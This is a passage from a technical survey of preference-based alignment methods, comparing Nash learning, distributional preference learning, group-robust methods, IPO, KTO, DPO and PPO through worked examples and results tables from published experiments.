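Reward learning still ranks the three responses. Their Borda scores are 51.5% for A, 51% for B and 47.5% for C, so RLHF without a KL penalty would train the model to always write A, even though 64% of people prefer C to A. If 3% of the population moved from the first group to the second, the model would always write B instead. A KL penalty makes the policy less extreme. With β = 0.1 and a reference model that writes all three equally often, the target policy for the original population writes A 45% of the time, B 39% and C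 16%.

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) introduces a method that first trains a preference model instead of giving each response its own score. The model takes two responses as input and estimates the chance that a person prefers one to the other. It can represent a cycle, such as A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, because it does not have to explain each choice as a difference between two scores.

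The method then treats training as a game between two policies. Each writes a response, and a policy's payoff is the chance that people prefer its response to the other one. The goal is a Nash equilibrium, a policy that wins at least half the time on average against any opponent. In the example this policy writes A 38% of the time, B 28% and C 34%. Against an opponent that always writes A, it gains when it writes C and loses when it writes B:

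0.34 × (0.64 − 0.36) − 0.28 × (0.67 − 0.33) = 0.

The same calculation gives zero for opponents that always write B or always write C, so no mixture of the three can beat it either. Moving 3% of the population from the first group to the second changes the percentages by only a few points. Social choice theorists call this rule maximal lotteries.

A language model has too many possible responses to list, so Munos and colleagues approach the equilibrium gradually. At each step, the current policy writes one response and an opponent writes another, and the preference model estimates the probability that the policy's response is better. The reward is that probability minus one half and minus a KL penalty. In their main algorithm, Nash-MD, the opponent is a blend of the current policy and the reference model. Training against the current policy alone risks cycling, like a rock-paper-scissors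 player who always counters the last move. They prove that with the blend, the policy itself converges to the equilibrium of the KL-penalised game if it can be any distribution. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also identifies a possible stability problem in simple self-play and proposes a different way to stabilise it.

Munos and colleagues tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts, using the language model PaLM 2 Large as the judge. Their six versions of Nash-MD differed in how much of the reference model they blended into the opponent. The judge preferred the best version to an RLHF model 60% of the time, and the worst version 28% of the time. A policy trained only against the fixed starting model beat the RLHF model 15% of the time. The researchers say the experiment does not show that Nash learning is superior, because the two methods relied on different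 learned models and they did little tuning. The experiment also cannot show whether the method serves a divided population better, because it used a single automated judge.

Nash learning counts wins, so it does not recover how strongly people prefer one response to another. In the sixty–forty example, it would always write A if nothing kept it near the reference model. It has a better distortion bound because the equilibrium policy does not lose on average to any permitted policy, including the one with the highest average value. This limits how far its own average value can fall below the highest.

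### Finding disagreement in a dataset

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested for hidden context in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. Annotators judged some pairs by which response was more helpful and others by which was less harmful, but when a reward model is trained on the combined data, its input does not include which instruction applied. The researchers used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, to measure how often each reward model scored the harmful response above a safe one. They also measured how often each model's scores matched annotators' judgments of helpfulness.

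| Training data | Prefers the harmful response | Agrees on helpfulness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

Their alternative, distributional preference learning, gives each response a range of possible scores instead of one. In one version, the model outputs a mean and a variance for each response and uses both to predict the chance that a person prefers one response to another. Wide ranges suggest that people disagree about a response, or that different instructions lead to different judgements of it. The researchers summarise this with r², the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between responses. It was 0.89 on the helpfulness data and 0.77 on the harmlessness data, but 0.53 on the two combined, so the method detected the mixture of instructions without any label for it.

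A developer can then be cautious and rank each response by the low end of its score range. In a second version of the method, which outputs probabilities for a list of possible scores, this reduced the rate of preferring harmful responses from 32.1% to 13.4%. Agreement on helpfulness stayed at 66.2%, two points below the ordinary reward model's. These tests covered only reward models, not a chatbot trained on the cautious scores. The disagreement was also between two sets of instructions, which is probably more clear-cut than disagreement between people who read the same instructions but want different things.

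### Protecting the worst-off group

Caution about disputed responses does not guarantee that any particular group does well. MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and colleagues proposed in 2024, directly aims to improve results for the worst-off group. Gölz and colleagues describe this kind of method as sorting users into clusters with similar preferences, learning a reward model for each cluster, and training the policy to raise the reward of the worst-off cluster.

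With the values used above (2 and 0 for the majority, 0 and 4 for the minority), such a policy would write A two thirds of the time, giving both groups an average value of 1.33. Always writing B gives a higher overall average, 1.6, but the majority gets 0. This calculation is valid only if a value of 1 is worth the same in both groups, and fitting separate reward models to comparisons cannot establish that.

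If the system knows which group a user belongs to, it does not have to compromise. Writing A for the majority and B for the minority gives an average value of 2.8. But real users belong to many groups at once, and building a separate policy for every combination would leave too little data for each. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) instead keeps one distribution over responses per group. Each user receives a weighted mixture of their groups' distributions, and each comparison they make updates all of those distributions.

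With enough comparisons, the method gives every listed group the same distortion bound that Nash learning gives the whole population. The bound approaches 1 for a group whose members share a favourite response, as long as the KL limit allows the policy to give that response every time. If group membership doesn't help predict what people want, the method has no advantage in the worst case. It also requires developers to name the groups in advance and to know each user's group during training and use.

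Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people in a public tasting. They treated each rating as the value that person placed on the coffee, gave each method one simulated comparison per person, and measured the results on people held out from training. The six overlapping groups included one with everyone and others based on age, gender, coffee expertise and working from home. For each method, they took the highest distortion in any group and averaged it over many runs.

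| Method | Worst-group distortion |
| --- | --- |
| Group-based method | 1.08 |
| No training (each coffee equally often) | 1.12 |
| Same method with everyone in one group | 1.25 |
| Nash learning | 1.28 |

The two methods that gave everyone the same mixture raised average value for the population but lowered it for several groups, so the worst-off group would have done better with no training. The experiment did not include RLHF or DPO. The researchers chose the groups partly by looking at a reserved sample of the data and included some whose tastes differed from the average, so the gap may be larger than it would be for groups chosen without looking at the data.

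The coffee results also support the most common reply to distortion bounds, which is that real populations may look nothing like the worst case. The simulated tasters always chose the coffee they had rated higher, with ties broken at random. The worst-case bound is infinite when people choose this way. Yet even for Nash learning's worst-off group, the best single mixture of coffees would have provided only about 28% more value on average. The bounds come from populations with a precise balance, such as a small group with intense preferences that exactly offsets a large group with weak ones. But there were only four coffees, far fewer than the possible answers to a prompt. Brodkey and colleagues also needed the tasters' ratings to measure the loss, which comparisons alone would not have revealed.

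## Does a model change when only the preference assumption is changed?

Models trained on the same data with different preference losses get different scores. Showing that the assumption about human preferences causes the difference is much harder, because changing the loss also changes how strongly each example affects training. In one trial, changing only the learning rate changed the final score as much as changing the loss did.

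### One objective with a replaceable part

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, wrote down a family of objectives called ΨPO. For a single prompt, the policy maximises

average of Ψ( P(y preferred to z) ) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the policy writes y, and z comes from whichever model supplied the responses for comparison. Ψ (psi) can be any function that never decreases. It sets how much a given chance of winning is worth.

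Suppose Ψ is the log-odds, log( p / (1 − p) ). If annotators follow Bradley-Terry, the log-odds of y over z is r(y) − r(z). Averaging over z leaves r(y) minus a constant, which gives the objective that RLHF and DPO share. If instead Ψ(p) = p, the policy maximises its plain chance of winning, less the KL penalty. This is identity preference optimisation (IPO). The two functions value the same improvement very differently:

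| Rise in the share of people who prefer y | Gain under IPO | Gain under log-odds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% to 60% | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| 90% to 99% | 0.09 | 2.40 |
| 90% to 100% | 0.10 | infinite |

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues say that IPO bypasses the Bradley-Terry assumption. That is true of its objective, which makes sense for any set of win probabilities, including those that form cycles. But IPO treats every percentage point of agreement as equally valuable, which is itself a value judgement.

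IPO still gives each response a single number, because a policy can only make a response more or less likely. Like DPO's, its result can therefore depend on which pairs are in the training data. In the earlier case, people prefer A to B, B to C and A to C, each 75% of the time. Training on only A–B and B–C gives A a log-odds gain over C of 0.50/β. Training on all three pairs equally gives 0.33/β, and training on only A–C gives 0.25/β.

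### Same order, different strength

The average chance that y beats z is the Borda score from the previous section, so IPO's target policy weights the reference model by exp( Borda(y) / β ). Bradley-Terry fitting ranks responses by the same score when both responses in each pair come independently from the same distribution. In that case, if the policy can be any distribution, IPO and DPO favour responses in the same order and differ only in how strongly. Switching to IPO would not have helped the 40% minority in the earlier example, because A still wins 54% of the comparisons.

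One of the paper's examples seems to contradict this. Of four responses, the fourth beats each of the others 75% of the time, while the first beats the second 99% of the time but loses to the third 75% of the time. The researchers report that at β = 0.1, IPO picks the fourth response and DPO picks the first, and they attribute DPO's choice to the 99% preference. Yet if every pair is equally common and data are unlimited, Bradley-Terry fitting scores the fourth response about 0.85 above the first, and DPO's target policy would produce the fourth roughly 5,000 times as often as the first. The reported result probably comes from the comparisons they sampled or some detail of training, rather than from the log-odds function.

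A fair comparison also has to allow for β, which has a different effect in each method. Suppose the reference model writes two responses equally often and a share p of annotators prefers the better one. DPO's target raises the annotators' odds to the power 1/β, as before, while IPO's gives the better response odds of exp( (p − ½) / β ). Setting β to 1 for DPO and 0.153 for IPO makes them agree at p = 95%, which leaves only the difference in shape:

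| Annotators who prefer the better response | DPO writes it | IPO writes it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 54% | 54% | 57% |
| 75% | 75% | 84% |
| 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 100% | 100% | 96% |

The DPO and IPO targets stay within about nine percentage points of each other. The most important difference is in the last row, where only DPO's target gives the worse response zero probability.

### IPO in practice

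To train on recorded choices, IPO uses a squared error. Let h be the log-ratio gap, meaning how much training has raised the log-odds of the chosen response over the rejected one. The loss for each comparison is

( h − 1/(2β) )².

With β = 0.1, the target gap for each recorded win is exactly 5 nats. If 75% of verdicts on a pair favour A and 25% favour B, the best fit is the weighted average of +5 and −5, which is 2.5 nats. This matches the target policy above.

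The paper's tests involve no language model. In one test, the dataset contains three responses and one verdict per pair: A beats B, B beats C, and A beats C. DPO ended up always choosing A, whatever the value of β, because it fits unanimous comparisons without bound, as described earlier. IPO's target for the same data is 45% A, 32% B and 23% C at β = 1, and 96% A at β = 0.1. So under IPO, β does control the distance from the reference model.

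That control is incomplete. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that IPO limits the ratio between two responses' probabilities, not how far each one moves from the reference model. Likelihood displacement therefore remains possible, as under DPO. (With responses sampled from the policy as it trains, IPO becomes equivalent to the Nash-MD method of the previous section, according to *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024).)

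### KTO and prospect theory

KTO does without comparisons. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, train on single responses marked good or bad, and they take their model of the person from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge gambles. In its 1992 version, people value an outcome z by comparing it with a reference point z₀. With the median values from experiments on monetary gambles, the value is

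(z − z₀)^0.88 for a gain, and −2.25 (z₀ − z)^0.88 for a loss.

Losing $100 therefore weighs 2.25 times as much as winning $100, and winning $200 feels only 1.84 times as good as winning $100.

KTO replaces z with log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ), the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of response y. A good response has the value σ( β(z − z₀) ) and a bad one has σ( β(z₀ − z) ). Training raises the average value. Not much of the original theory is left:

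| | Prospect theory | KTO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What has value | Money won or lost | A rise or fall in a response's log-probability |
| Reference point | The person's own starting point or expectation | The policy's KL divergence from the reference model |
| Curve | Keeps rising and falling | Levels off in both directions |
| Weight of losses to gains | 2.25 to 1 | 1 to 1 by default |
| Rare events | People overweight them | Left out |

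Ethayarajh and colleagues use the logistic curve because the original power function made training numerically unstable. They drop the treatment of rare events because people never see a language model's full distribution. They estimate the reference point by pairing prompts with responses to other prompts in the same batch, and admit that this estimate is biased. After correcting for unequal numbers of good and bad examples, they recommend weighting the good ones between 1 and 1.5 times as heavily as the bad. This is the reverse of the loss aversion Kahneman and Tversky found, although Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest weighting bad examples more heavily for tasks such as avoiding toxic text.

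Their ablations show which parts matter. They trained one 7-billion-parameter model for a single pass over UltraFeedback and tested it on GSM8K (school mathematics) and BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning tasks):

| Loss | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | 40.0% | 44.1% |
| KTO | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| KTO without the reference point | 49.5% | 49.0% |
| KTO with bad examples weighted double | 47.0% | 30.5% |
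| KTO with a curve shaped like DPO's | 42.5% | 43.2% |
| KTO with a straight line | 42.0% | 6.1% |

The setting closest to human loss aversion made the model worse on both tests. Giving KTO a curve like DPO's, which keeps getting steeper as a good response becomes less likely, brought its scores close to DPO's. Most of KTO's lead in this experiment therefore seems to come from the S-shaped curve rather than the switch to single responses. But a curve can improve results in school mathematics without describing how annotators judge answers.

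### What KTO does with comparisons

Most public preference data consist of pairs, so Ethayarajh and colleagues mark the chosen response in each pair as good and the rejected one as bad. They call this naive, and it adds the assumption that the zero point between good and bad always falls between the two responses, so the better of two poor answers counts as good. A real thumbs-up would show where the zero point is, which Bradley-Terry scores can't do.

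The conversion also changes what happens when people disagree. In the example of the two birthday toasts, 54% of annotators prefer the better one, so after conversion 54% of the marks on that toast are good and 46% are bad. At any given point in training, a good mark pushes the toast's probability up exactly as hard as a bad mark pushes it down, so the net push is always upward for this toast and downward for the other. A larger majority speeds this up, but any majority eventually produces a policy that always writes the more popular toast. KTO resembles repeated best-of-n selection in this respect, although in practice developers stop training well before that point.

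Ethayarajh and colleagues consider this an advantage of KTO. They prove that a KTO update raises the relative likelihood of the majority's response, whereas DPO can leave the minority's response more likely. But as explained earlier, DPO also raises the odds of the majority's response, up to a point that depends on the size of the majority. KTO has no such stopping point. As with best-of-n, which method is better depends on why people disagree.

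### How hard each loss pushes

At the first training step, the gradients of all three losses point in the same direction for a given pair but differ in size. With β = 0.1, the multiplier is 0.05 for DPO, 0.025 for KTO (counting both halves of the pair) and 10 for IPO. Optimisers such as Adam rescale gradients, which removes most of a constant difference like this, but not the differences that appear later as the model changes more on some examples than on others.

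The table gives the push relative to the first step, at β = 0.1. For DPO and IPO, the first column is the log-ratio gap between the chosen and rejected responses. For KTO, it is how far a single good response is above the reference point.

| Position (nats) | DPO | IPO | KTO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −20 | 1.76 | 5.00 | 0.42 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.76 | 0 | 0.94 |
| 20 | 0.24 | −3.00 | 0.42 |

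On an example at −20, the model has moved firmly against the label. If the label is a mistake, KTO's low weight is appropriate and IPO does the most damage. If the label is correct but hard to learn, a model trained with KTO may never learn it, as Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge. Each column follows from an assumption about people but also determines how training handles noisy or difficult data, and a benchmark score cannot separate these two effects.

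### Trials on the same data

The largest of these trials is Ethayarajh and colleagues' own. They trained seven models, from 1.4 to 30 billion parameters, on a mixture of three datasets that includes Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. GPT-4 judged each model's answers against the target responses for supervised fine-tuning, on helpfulness, harmlessness and conciseness combined. When supervised fine-tuning came first, KTO was competitive with DPO at every size. Without that stage, KTO did better on the three Llama models, significantly so at 7 and 30 billion parameters, but the two methods did not differ significantly on the four Pythia models.

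Length is probably part of the reason, because DPO without prior fine-tuning produced much longer answers that rambled and invented whole conversations, and the judge had instructions to value conciseness. The learning rate probably put KTO at a disadvantage. The researchers used DPO's usual rate for every method by default, but they say KTO's best rate is two to ten times higher.

In a separate run with Mistral 7B on the OpenAssistant dataset, DPO had a win rate of 60.0% and KTO 65.2%, with 90% intervals of just under four points either way. KTO still reached 63.1% when trained on only one response per prompt, which cut the training data by 72%.

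The same study included a cruder baseline with no model of choice. It gave every chosen response a reward of +1 and every rejected one −1, then trained on those rewards with an offline version of PPO. The baseline matched DPO on every model except the largest. The ties at up to 7 billion parameters are weak evidence, because preference training added almost nothing to supervised fine-tuning at those sizes. The tie at 13 billion is more informative, because preference training did help there.

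In *Style-Debiased DPO*, Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026) used DPO, IPO and KTO under the same conditions to improve an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's recall of facts from 265 articles. The model had already been trained on synthetic versions of the articles. In each of 52,582 pairs, the chosen response was a prepared correct answer and the rejected response was the model's own. Before preference training, the model correctly answered 56.21% of four-way multiple-choice questions about the articles without access to the text.

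| Loss | Learning rate | Best checkpoint | End of training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | Standard | 56.01% | 54.64% |
| KTO | Standard | 56.05% | 54.47% |
| IPO | Standard | 55.68% | 45.98% |
| DPO | Doubled | 52.77% | 47.01% |
| DPO | Halved | 56.53% | 56.27% |

The best checkpoints for the three losses score within 0.4 points of one another, and none beats the untrained starting point. Each result comes from one random seed, and the researchers' own method had a standard deviation of 1.75 points across seeds. Only IPO's final score stands out, at nearly nine points below DPO's, but DPO's final score changes by slightly more than that between the halved and doubled learning rates.

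Length normalisation may explain why IPO collapsed even though it was designed to cope with one-sided data like this, in which the prepared answer wins every comparison. This version of IPO averages log-probabilities over the tokens of a response, while the original adds them up. The target gap of 5 nats therefore applies to the average token, so the chosen response has to gain on the rejected one by a factor of about 148 per token. The original loss would spread the same 5 nats over the whole response, which is about 5% per token for a response of 100 tokens. A token's probability cannot exceed 1, so much of the gap probably had to come from making the model's own answers less likely, and about two thirds of those answers were correct. By the end, only 55% of IPO's outputs followed the required answer format, compared with 97% for DPO.

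Changes that kept the same choice model improved scores more. Counting an equal number of tokens from each response raised DPO's best score to 57.32%. Yamamoto and Kawahara's method reverses the preference whenever the rejected answer is factually correct, using a weight chosen to cancel differences in style. Its best scores averaged 58.55% over three seeds.

IPO also came last in a preliminary comparison in *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), where models learned to write Amazon reviews in the style of particular users. The score, ROUGE-1, measures word overlap with the user's actual review. On film and television reviews, DPO scored 0.355, KTO 0.352 and IPO 0.252. On music reviews, they scored 0.371, 0.364 and 0.161. DPO and KTO again scored almost the same. The paper doesn't describe tuning each loss separately, so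 IPO's lower scores could reflect an unsuitable β or learning rate.

In these two 2026 trials, the researchers constructed the pairs themselves, so there were no annotator choices against which to judge a choice model. Testing the assumption would require several human verdicts on each pair, because the target policies differ according to the size of the majority. It would also require tuning β and the learning rate separately for each loss and comparing the resulting models at the same KL divergence.

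The trials provide even less evidence about behaviour that matters for alignment. The closest measure was GPT-4's judgements in the KTO study, but each combined harmlessness with helpfulness and conciseness. Yamamoto and Kawahara ran TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, but they list scores only for DPO and their own method. None of the three studies gives separate figures for how often models trained with each loss flattered users, deceived them or complied with harmful requests.

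## Do the three methods give different models when trained on the same comparisons?

Reward-model RLHF usually produces slightly better models than DPO from the same comparisons. The best-supported explanation is that reinforcement learning trains the policy on its own fresh responses. The preference assumption is unlikely to be the reason, because both methods fit Bradley-Terry to the same choices. Fine-tuning on top-scored responses comes close to DPO in some trials and falls far behind in others. The size of the gap seems to depend heavily on which model wrote those responses.

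### PPO and DPO on five datasets

The cleanest comparison is *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which trained TÜLU 2, a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with supervised fine-tuning, with DPO and with PPO on five preference datasets. Both methods received the same labelled pairs, at most 60,908 per dataset. PPO took its prompts from the same dataset, and its reward model also started from TÜLU 2. Before this training, TÜLU 2 averaged 56.8 across 11 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following.

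| Dataset | DPO | PPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| StackExchange (votes on posted answers) | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 (users' votes) | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| Anthropic helpfulness and harmlessness | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar (synthetic) | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback (synthetic) | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO wins every row, by 0.7 points on average. (One sentence in the paper has DPO ahead in a follow-up on Llama 3 8B, but the reported scores are 64.9 for PPO and 64.1 for DPO.)

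The differences on individual skills are larger than the average and go in both directions. PPO scored 2.9 points higher than DPO on coding and 2.5 points lower on truthfulness. Its 2.3-point lead on safety comes entirely from training on Chatbot Arena, which lowered the safety score from 91.8 to 79.4 with PPO and 67.3 with DPO. On the other four datasets, DPO was very slightly safer. Ivison and colleagues suspect that Chatbot Arena's volunteers tend to prefer more toxic answers. If so, both methods learned a preference the volunteers really had, and DPO learned it more thoroughly.

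PPO models were also far more likely to reason step by step on mathematics problems, even without examples in the prompt. PPO samples new answers during training, so it can reinforce step-by-step reasoning that appears in those answers and receives a high reward, whereas DPO can learn it only from the recorded pairs. This difference would explain part of the gain in reasoning, though the experiment doesn't test that explanation.

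The switch from DPO to PPO changed several things at once. PPO trains on fresh samples, uses a separate reward model, has its own settings to tune, and may move the model a different distance from the reference model. Other experiments vary some of these factors one at a time.

### The choice of data matters more

Ivison and colleagues also trained the same model with DPO on 14 preference datasets, and its average score ranged from 51.5 for a later Chatbot Arena release to 61.0 for UltraFeedback. Even among the five datasets in the table, DPO scores differed by up to 6.3 points, while changing the algorithm on the same data changed the score by at most 1.2.

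This comparison depends partly on which datasets were included, since a sufficiently bad dataset can make the effect of data arbitrarily large. The 14 datasets also differ in size, from about 7,000 pairs to 500,000. A narrower comparison within UltraFeedback is more informative because the responses were the same. A language model had rated each response overall and also on separate qualities such as helpfulness and truthfulness. Pairs based on the overall rating gave a score of 60.3, and pairs based on the average of the separate ratings gave 61.0. Changing how the judgement was requested therefore raised the score by 0.7 points, the same as the average gain from PPO.

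Later work on newer models confirms that the choice of data matters, though the spread is smaller. *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) trained two models with DPO on each of five datasets, using identical training settings. Averaged over 14 benchmarks, Llama 3.1 8B scored 50.1 before DPO and between 50.2 and 54.0 afterward, depending on the dataset. Qwen 2.5 7B scored 56.6 before and between 57.0 and 59.6 afterward.

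Djuhera and colleagues then checked the recorded preferences with an independent reward model. In four of the five datasets, it scored the chosen response above the rejected one in only 70–80% of pairs. They treat the rest as mostly faulty labels, and a mixture filtered partly by this check beat their best single dataset with 30% fewer pairs. But disagreement at this rate need not mean the labels are wrong. InstructGPT's trained labellers disagreed with one another about as often, and when people only narrowly prefer one response, a single labeller will often choose the other. Filtering by a reward model therefore removes minority opinions as well as mistakes.

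### Fresh samples or a fixed dataset

DPO can raise the probability of a response that appears in none of the comparisons. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, using a small simulation with eight prompts and eight possible responses. DPO raised the probability of one response outside the data from 11% to 23%. The reward model also overrated some unseen responses, but PPO sampled them and the KL penalty kept them rare.

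In theoretical terms, this point is about coverage, meaning how well the recorded responses represent what a policy might write. According to a theorem by Song and colleagues, summarised by Raheja and Pochhi, DPO needs data that cover every policy it might end up with, while online reinforcement learning needs data that cover only the best one. Song and colleagues also propose a hybrid, HyPO, which keeps DPO's loss on the fixed pairs but computes a KL penalty on fresh samples. These samples need no new preference labels because they are only used to penalise drift.

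Xu and colleagues tested the effect on a real dataset, SafeRLHF, in which people labelled answers for helpfulness and safety. When both answers in a pair were safe, the more helpful one counted as preferred, and otherwise the safer one did. The policy was Llama 2 7B, fine-tuned on general instructions. Separate scoring models, which played no part in training, measured helpfulness (relative to a released model called Beaver) and the share of safe answers:

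| Training | Helpfulness | Safe answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | −2.62 | 41.6% |
| DPO | −4.19 | 55.4% |
| DPO after fine-tuning on the dataset's safe answers | −1.62 | 71.8% |
| Same, without pairs of two unsafe answers | 2.46 | 80.8% |
| Same, also without pairs of two safe answers | −2.86 | 95.8% |
| DPO, four rounds on fresh samples | −2.96 | 99.9% |
| PPO | 1.69 | 99.5% |
| PPO after fine-tuning on the dataset's safe answers | 4.47 | 99.6% |

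Bringing the starting model closer to the data raised DPO's safety by 16 points without any change to the loss. Training on fresh samples raised it more. In each round of this iterated version, the model generated new answers, a reward model labelled them, and the latest model became the reference for the next round. Iterated DPO matched PPO on safety but not on helpfulness.

Iteration also strengthens optimisation. If each round reaches its target and the scores stay fixed, M rounds with a moving reference weight the original model's probabilities by exp(Mr/β), the same as one round with β divided by M. This can't explain the poor helpfulness score, which was already −3.22 after the first round. The reward model's labels may have favoured safety so strongly that DPO training did little to encourage helpfulness, but PPO avoided this problem, and the paper doesn't explain how.

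The paper's main comparison is between PPO and the DPO run with 95.8% safe answers. The DPO run just before it in the table was more helpful than plain PPO, so which method looks more helpful depends on the filtering. The fairest comparison is between PPO and DPO after the same fine-tuning on safe answers, where PPO is both more helpful and safer.

On Anthropic's comparisons, again with Llama 2 7B, an outside reward model scored DPO at 0.611, iterated DPO at 0.678 and PPO at 0.718. Using fresh samples in iterated DPO closed about 60% of the gap between DPO and PPO. GPT-4 preferred PPO's answers to DPO's 42% of the time and preferred DPO's 30% of the time, with ties on the rest. PPO's lead over iterated DPO was smaller, at 36% to 28%.

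These results are from 2024, and later work supports the view that fresh samples matter. In Swamy and colleagues' summarisation experiment, described earlier, keeping the DPO loss and changing only where the pairs came from raised the win rate. But in Shi and colleagues' comparison, online DPO beat RLHF when the reward model was the weaker component, so sampling from the policy doesn't by itself guarantee that reinforcement learning will do better.

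### Tuning and distance from the reference model

A badly tuned PPO run can reverse the result. Starting from a basic version of PPO, Xu and colleagues rescaled the advantages (how much better each sample did than expected) within a batch, then enlarged the batch, then let the reference model slowly follow the policy.

| Version | Dialogue score | Introductory coding problems solved |
| --- | --- | --- |
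| Starting model | 0.532 | 38.6% |
| Basic PPO | 0.706 | 18.0% |
| + rescaled advantages | 0.716 | 38.1% |
| + larger batch | 0.716 | 42.3% |
| + moving reference model | 0.718 | 44.4% |

The coding column is for a 34-billion-parameter Code Llama, which had five attempts at each problem. On dialogue, tuning hardly mattered, and even basic PPO scored above both versions of DPO. On coding, basic PPO did much worse than iterated DPO (34.2%), and tuned PPO did much better. A coding study that tested only basic PPO could therefore have concluded that DPO was the better method.

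The last row also gives a rough test of whether PPO leads because its policy moves further from the starting model. Updating the reference model to follow the policy lets the policy move further for the same penalty. This added two points on coding and almost nothing on dialogue, so the extra distance probably explains little of PPO's lead on dialogue.

Coding is a poor test of the preference assumption because programs either passed the test cases or failed them. On CodeContests, a harder set of programming problems, DPO training on the dataset's correct and incorrect programs reduced the model's success rate from 15.2% to zero, and the model wrote meaningless fragments. PPO reached 22.4%. Correct programs won every comparison with incorrect ones, and DPO's fitted gaps grow without limit when preferences are unanimous. The programs also came from outside the model. Likelihood displacement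 would produce this kind of collapse, but Xu and colleagues do not report the probabilities needed to confirm it.

### A larger reward model

A better reward model improves answer selection much more than it improves PPO. Ivison and colleagues compared reward models of 13 billion and 70 billion parameters, trained on the same UltraFeedback pairs. When they used each to pick the best of 16 responses from the unchanged starting model, the average score on benchmarks that require long answers rose by 5.8 points with the smaller model and 10.3 with the larger. In PPO, switching from the smaller reward model to the larger raised the overall average from 62.2 to 62.8, with most of the gain on school mathematics (53% to 58%).

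RewardBench, the standard test of reward models, was no better at predicting the policy's performance. It checks whether a reward model ranks known pairs correctly. Training the 13-billion-parameter reward model on more datasets raised its RewardBench score from 61.0 to 79.8, but the PPO policy trained with it scored 61.6, slightly worse than before.

This makes reward-model size an unlikely explanation for the original gap between PPO and DPO, since the reward model and the policy were the same size in those runs. It also gives some reason to doubt that best-of-n can predict the results of reinforcement learning with less compute, because best-of-16 only requires the reward model to rank 16 ordinary responses, while PPO requires it to stay accurate as the policy changes.

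### What the rejected responses add

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning learns only from winners, while DPO also pushes down the losers. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, varied the two sides of the pair separately. They collected five responses to each prompt from existing datasets and other models, graded them with a 27-billion-parameter reward model, and trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. On the 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts, the results included:

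| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | Instruction following | TruthfulQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | 12.7 | 74.3 | 46.8 |
| DPO, second-worst over worst | 25.8 | 76.5 | 56.1 |
| DPO, best over second-best | 33.6 | 76.0 | 58.7 |
| DPO, best over worst | 36.5 | 77.4 | 62.2 |
| DPO, best over the model's current samples | 37.6 | 74.5 | 58.0 |
| Fine-tuning on the best response alone | 35.8 | 74.1 | 57.1 |

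The AlpacaEval 2 score is a win rate, judged by a language model and adjusted for length. Using a better winner raised the score by more than 10 points when the loser was always the worst response. Changing the loser while keeping the best response as the winner changed the score by about three points. Another set of runs kept the chosen responses identical and varied only the gap in quality, which changed the score by 0.8 to 1.4 points.

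Pan and colleagues conclude that the chosen response matters most. Results on AlpacaEval support this well, since fine-tuning on only the chosen responses does nearly as well as DPO. But DPO with the best and worst responses beats plain fine-tuning by 3.3 points on instruction following and 5.1 on TruthfulQA, so the rejected responses contribute something that a chat benchmark like AlpacaEval mostly doesn't measure.

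They also explain why the last two rows are so close. Suppose the policy writes A 70% of the time and B 30%, and each response has an adjustable number (a logit) that raises its probability. Raising A's logit slightly changes the log-probability of A by 0.3 per unit and that of B by −0.7. If the loser is a random sample from the policy, its average push is proportional to

0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.

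The same cancellation occurs in any model because probabilities sum to 1. At the start of training, DPO gives every pair the same weight, so only the push towards the winner remains, and DPO behaves like fine-tuning with a weak KL penalty.

The cancellation fails when a judge deliberately picks a bad sample as the loser. This helps reconcile Pan's result with Liu and colleagues' experiment, where DPO on ranked pairs clearly beat training on winners. In Liu's experiment, the model had written all the responses, and its best sample was only somewhat better than its usual output. There was therefore less to learn by imitating that sample, and more of the information came from the contrast with a chosen loser. Pan's winners often came from other models and were much better than what the student could write.

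The source of the rejected responses matters too. Pan and colleagues replaced part of the fixed data with rejected responses from the model being trained. When they replaced 10%, the AlpacaEval score rose from 34.5 to 39.4 with good chosen responses and from 25.8 to 27.7 with poor ones. TruthfulQA fell by about two points with the good chosen responses. For chat, a rejected response that the model might write itself seems to be more useful than one that is merely worse than the chosen response.

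### Rejection sampling followed by DPO

Many developers use the two methods in sequence. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues, 2026) measured what each stage adds when training models to predict the product of a chemical reaction. An answer counted as correct if it exactly matched the recorded molecule, so the experiment didn't involve human preferences.

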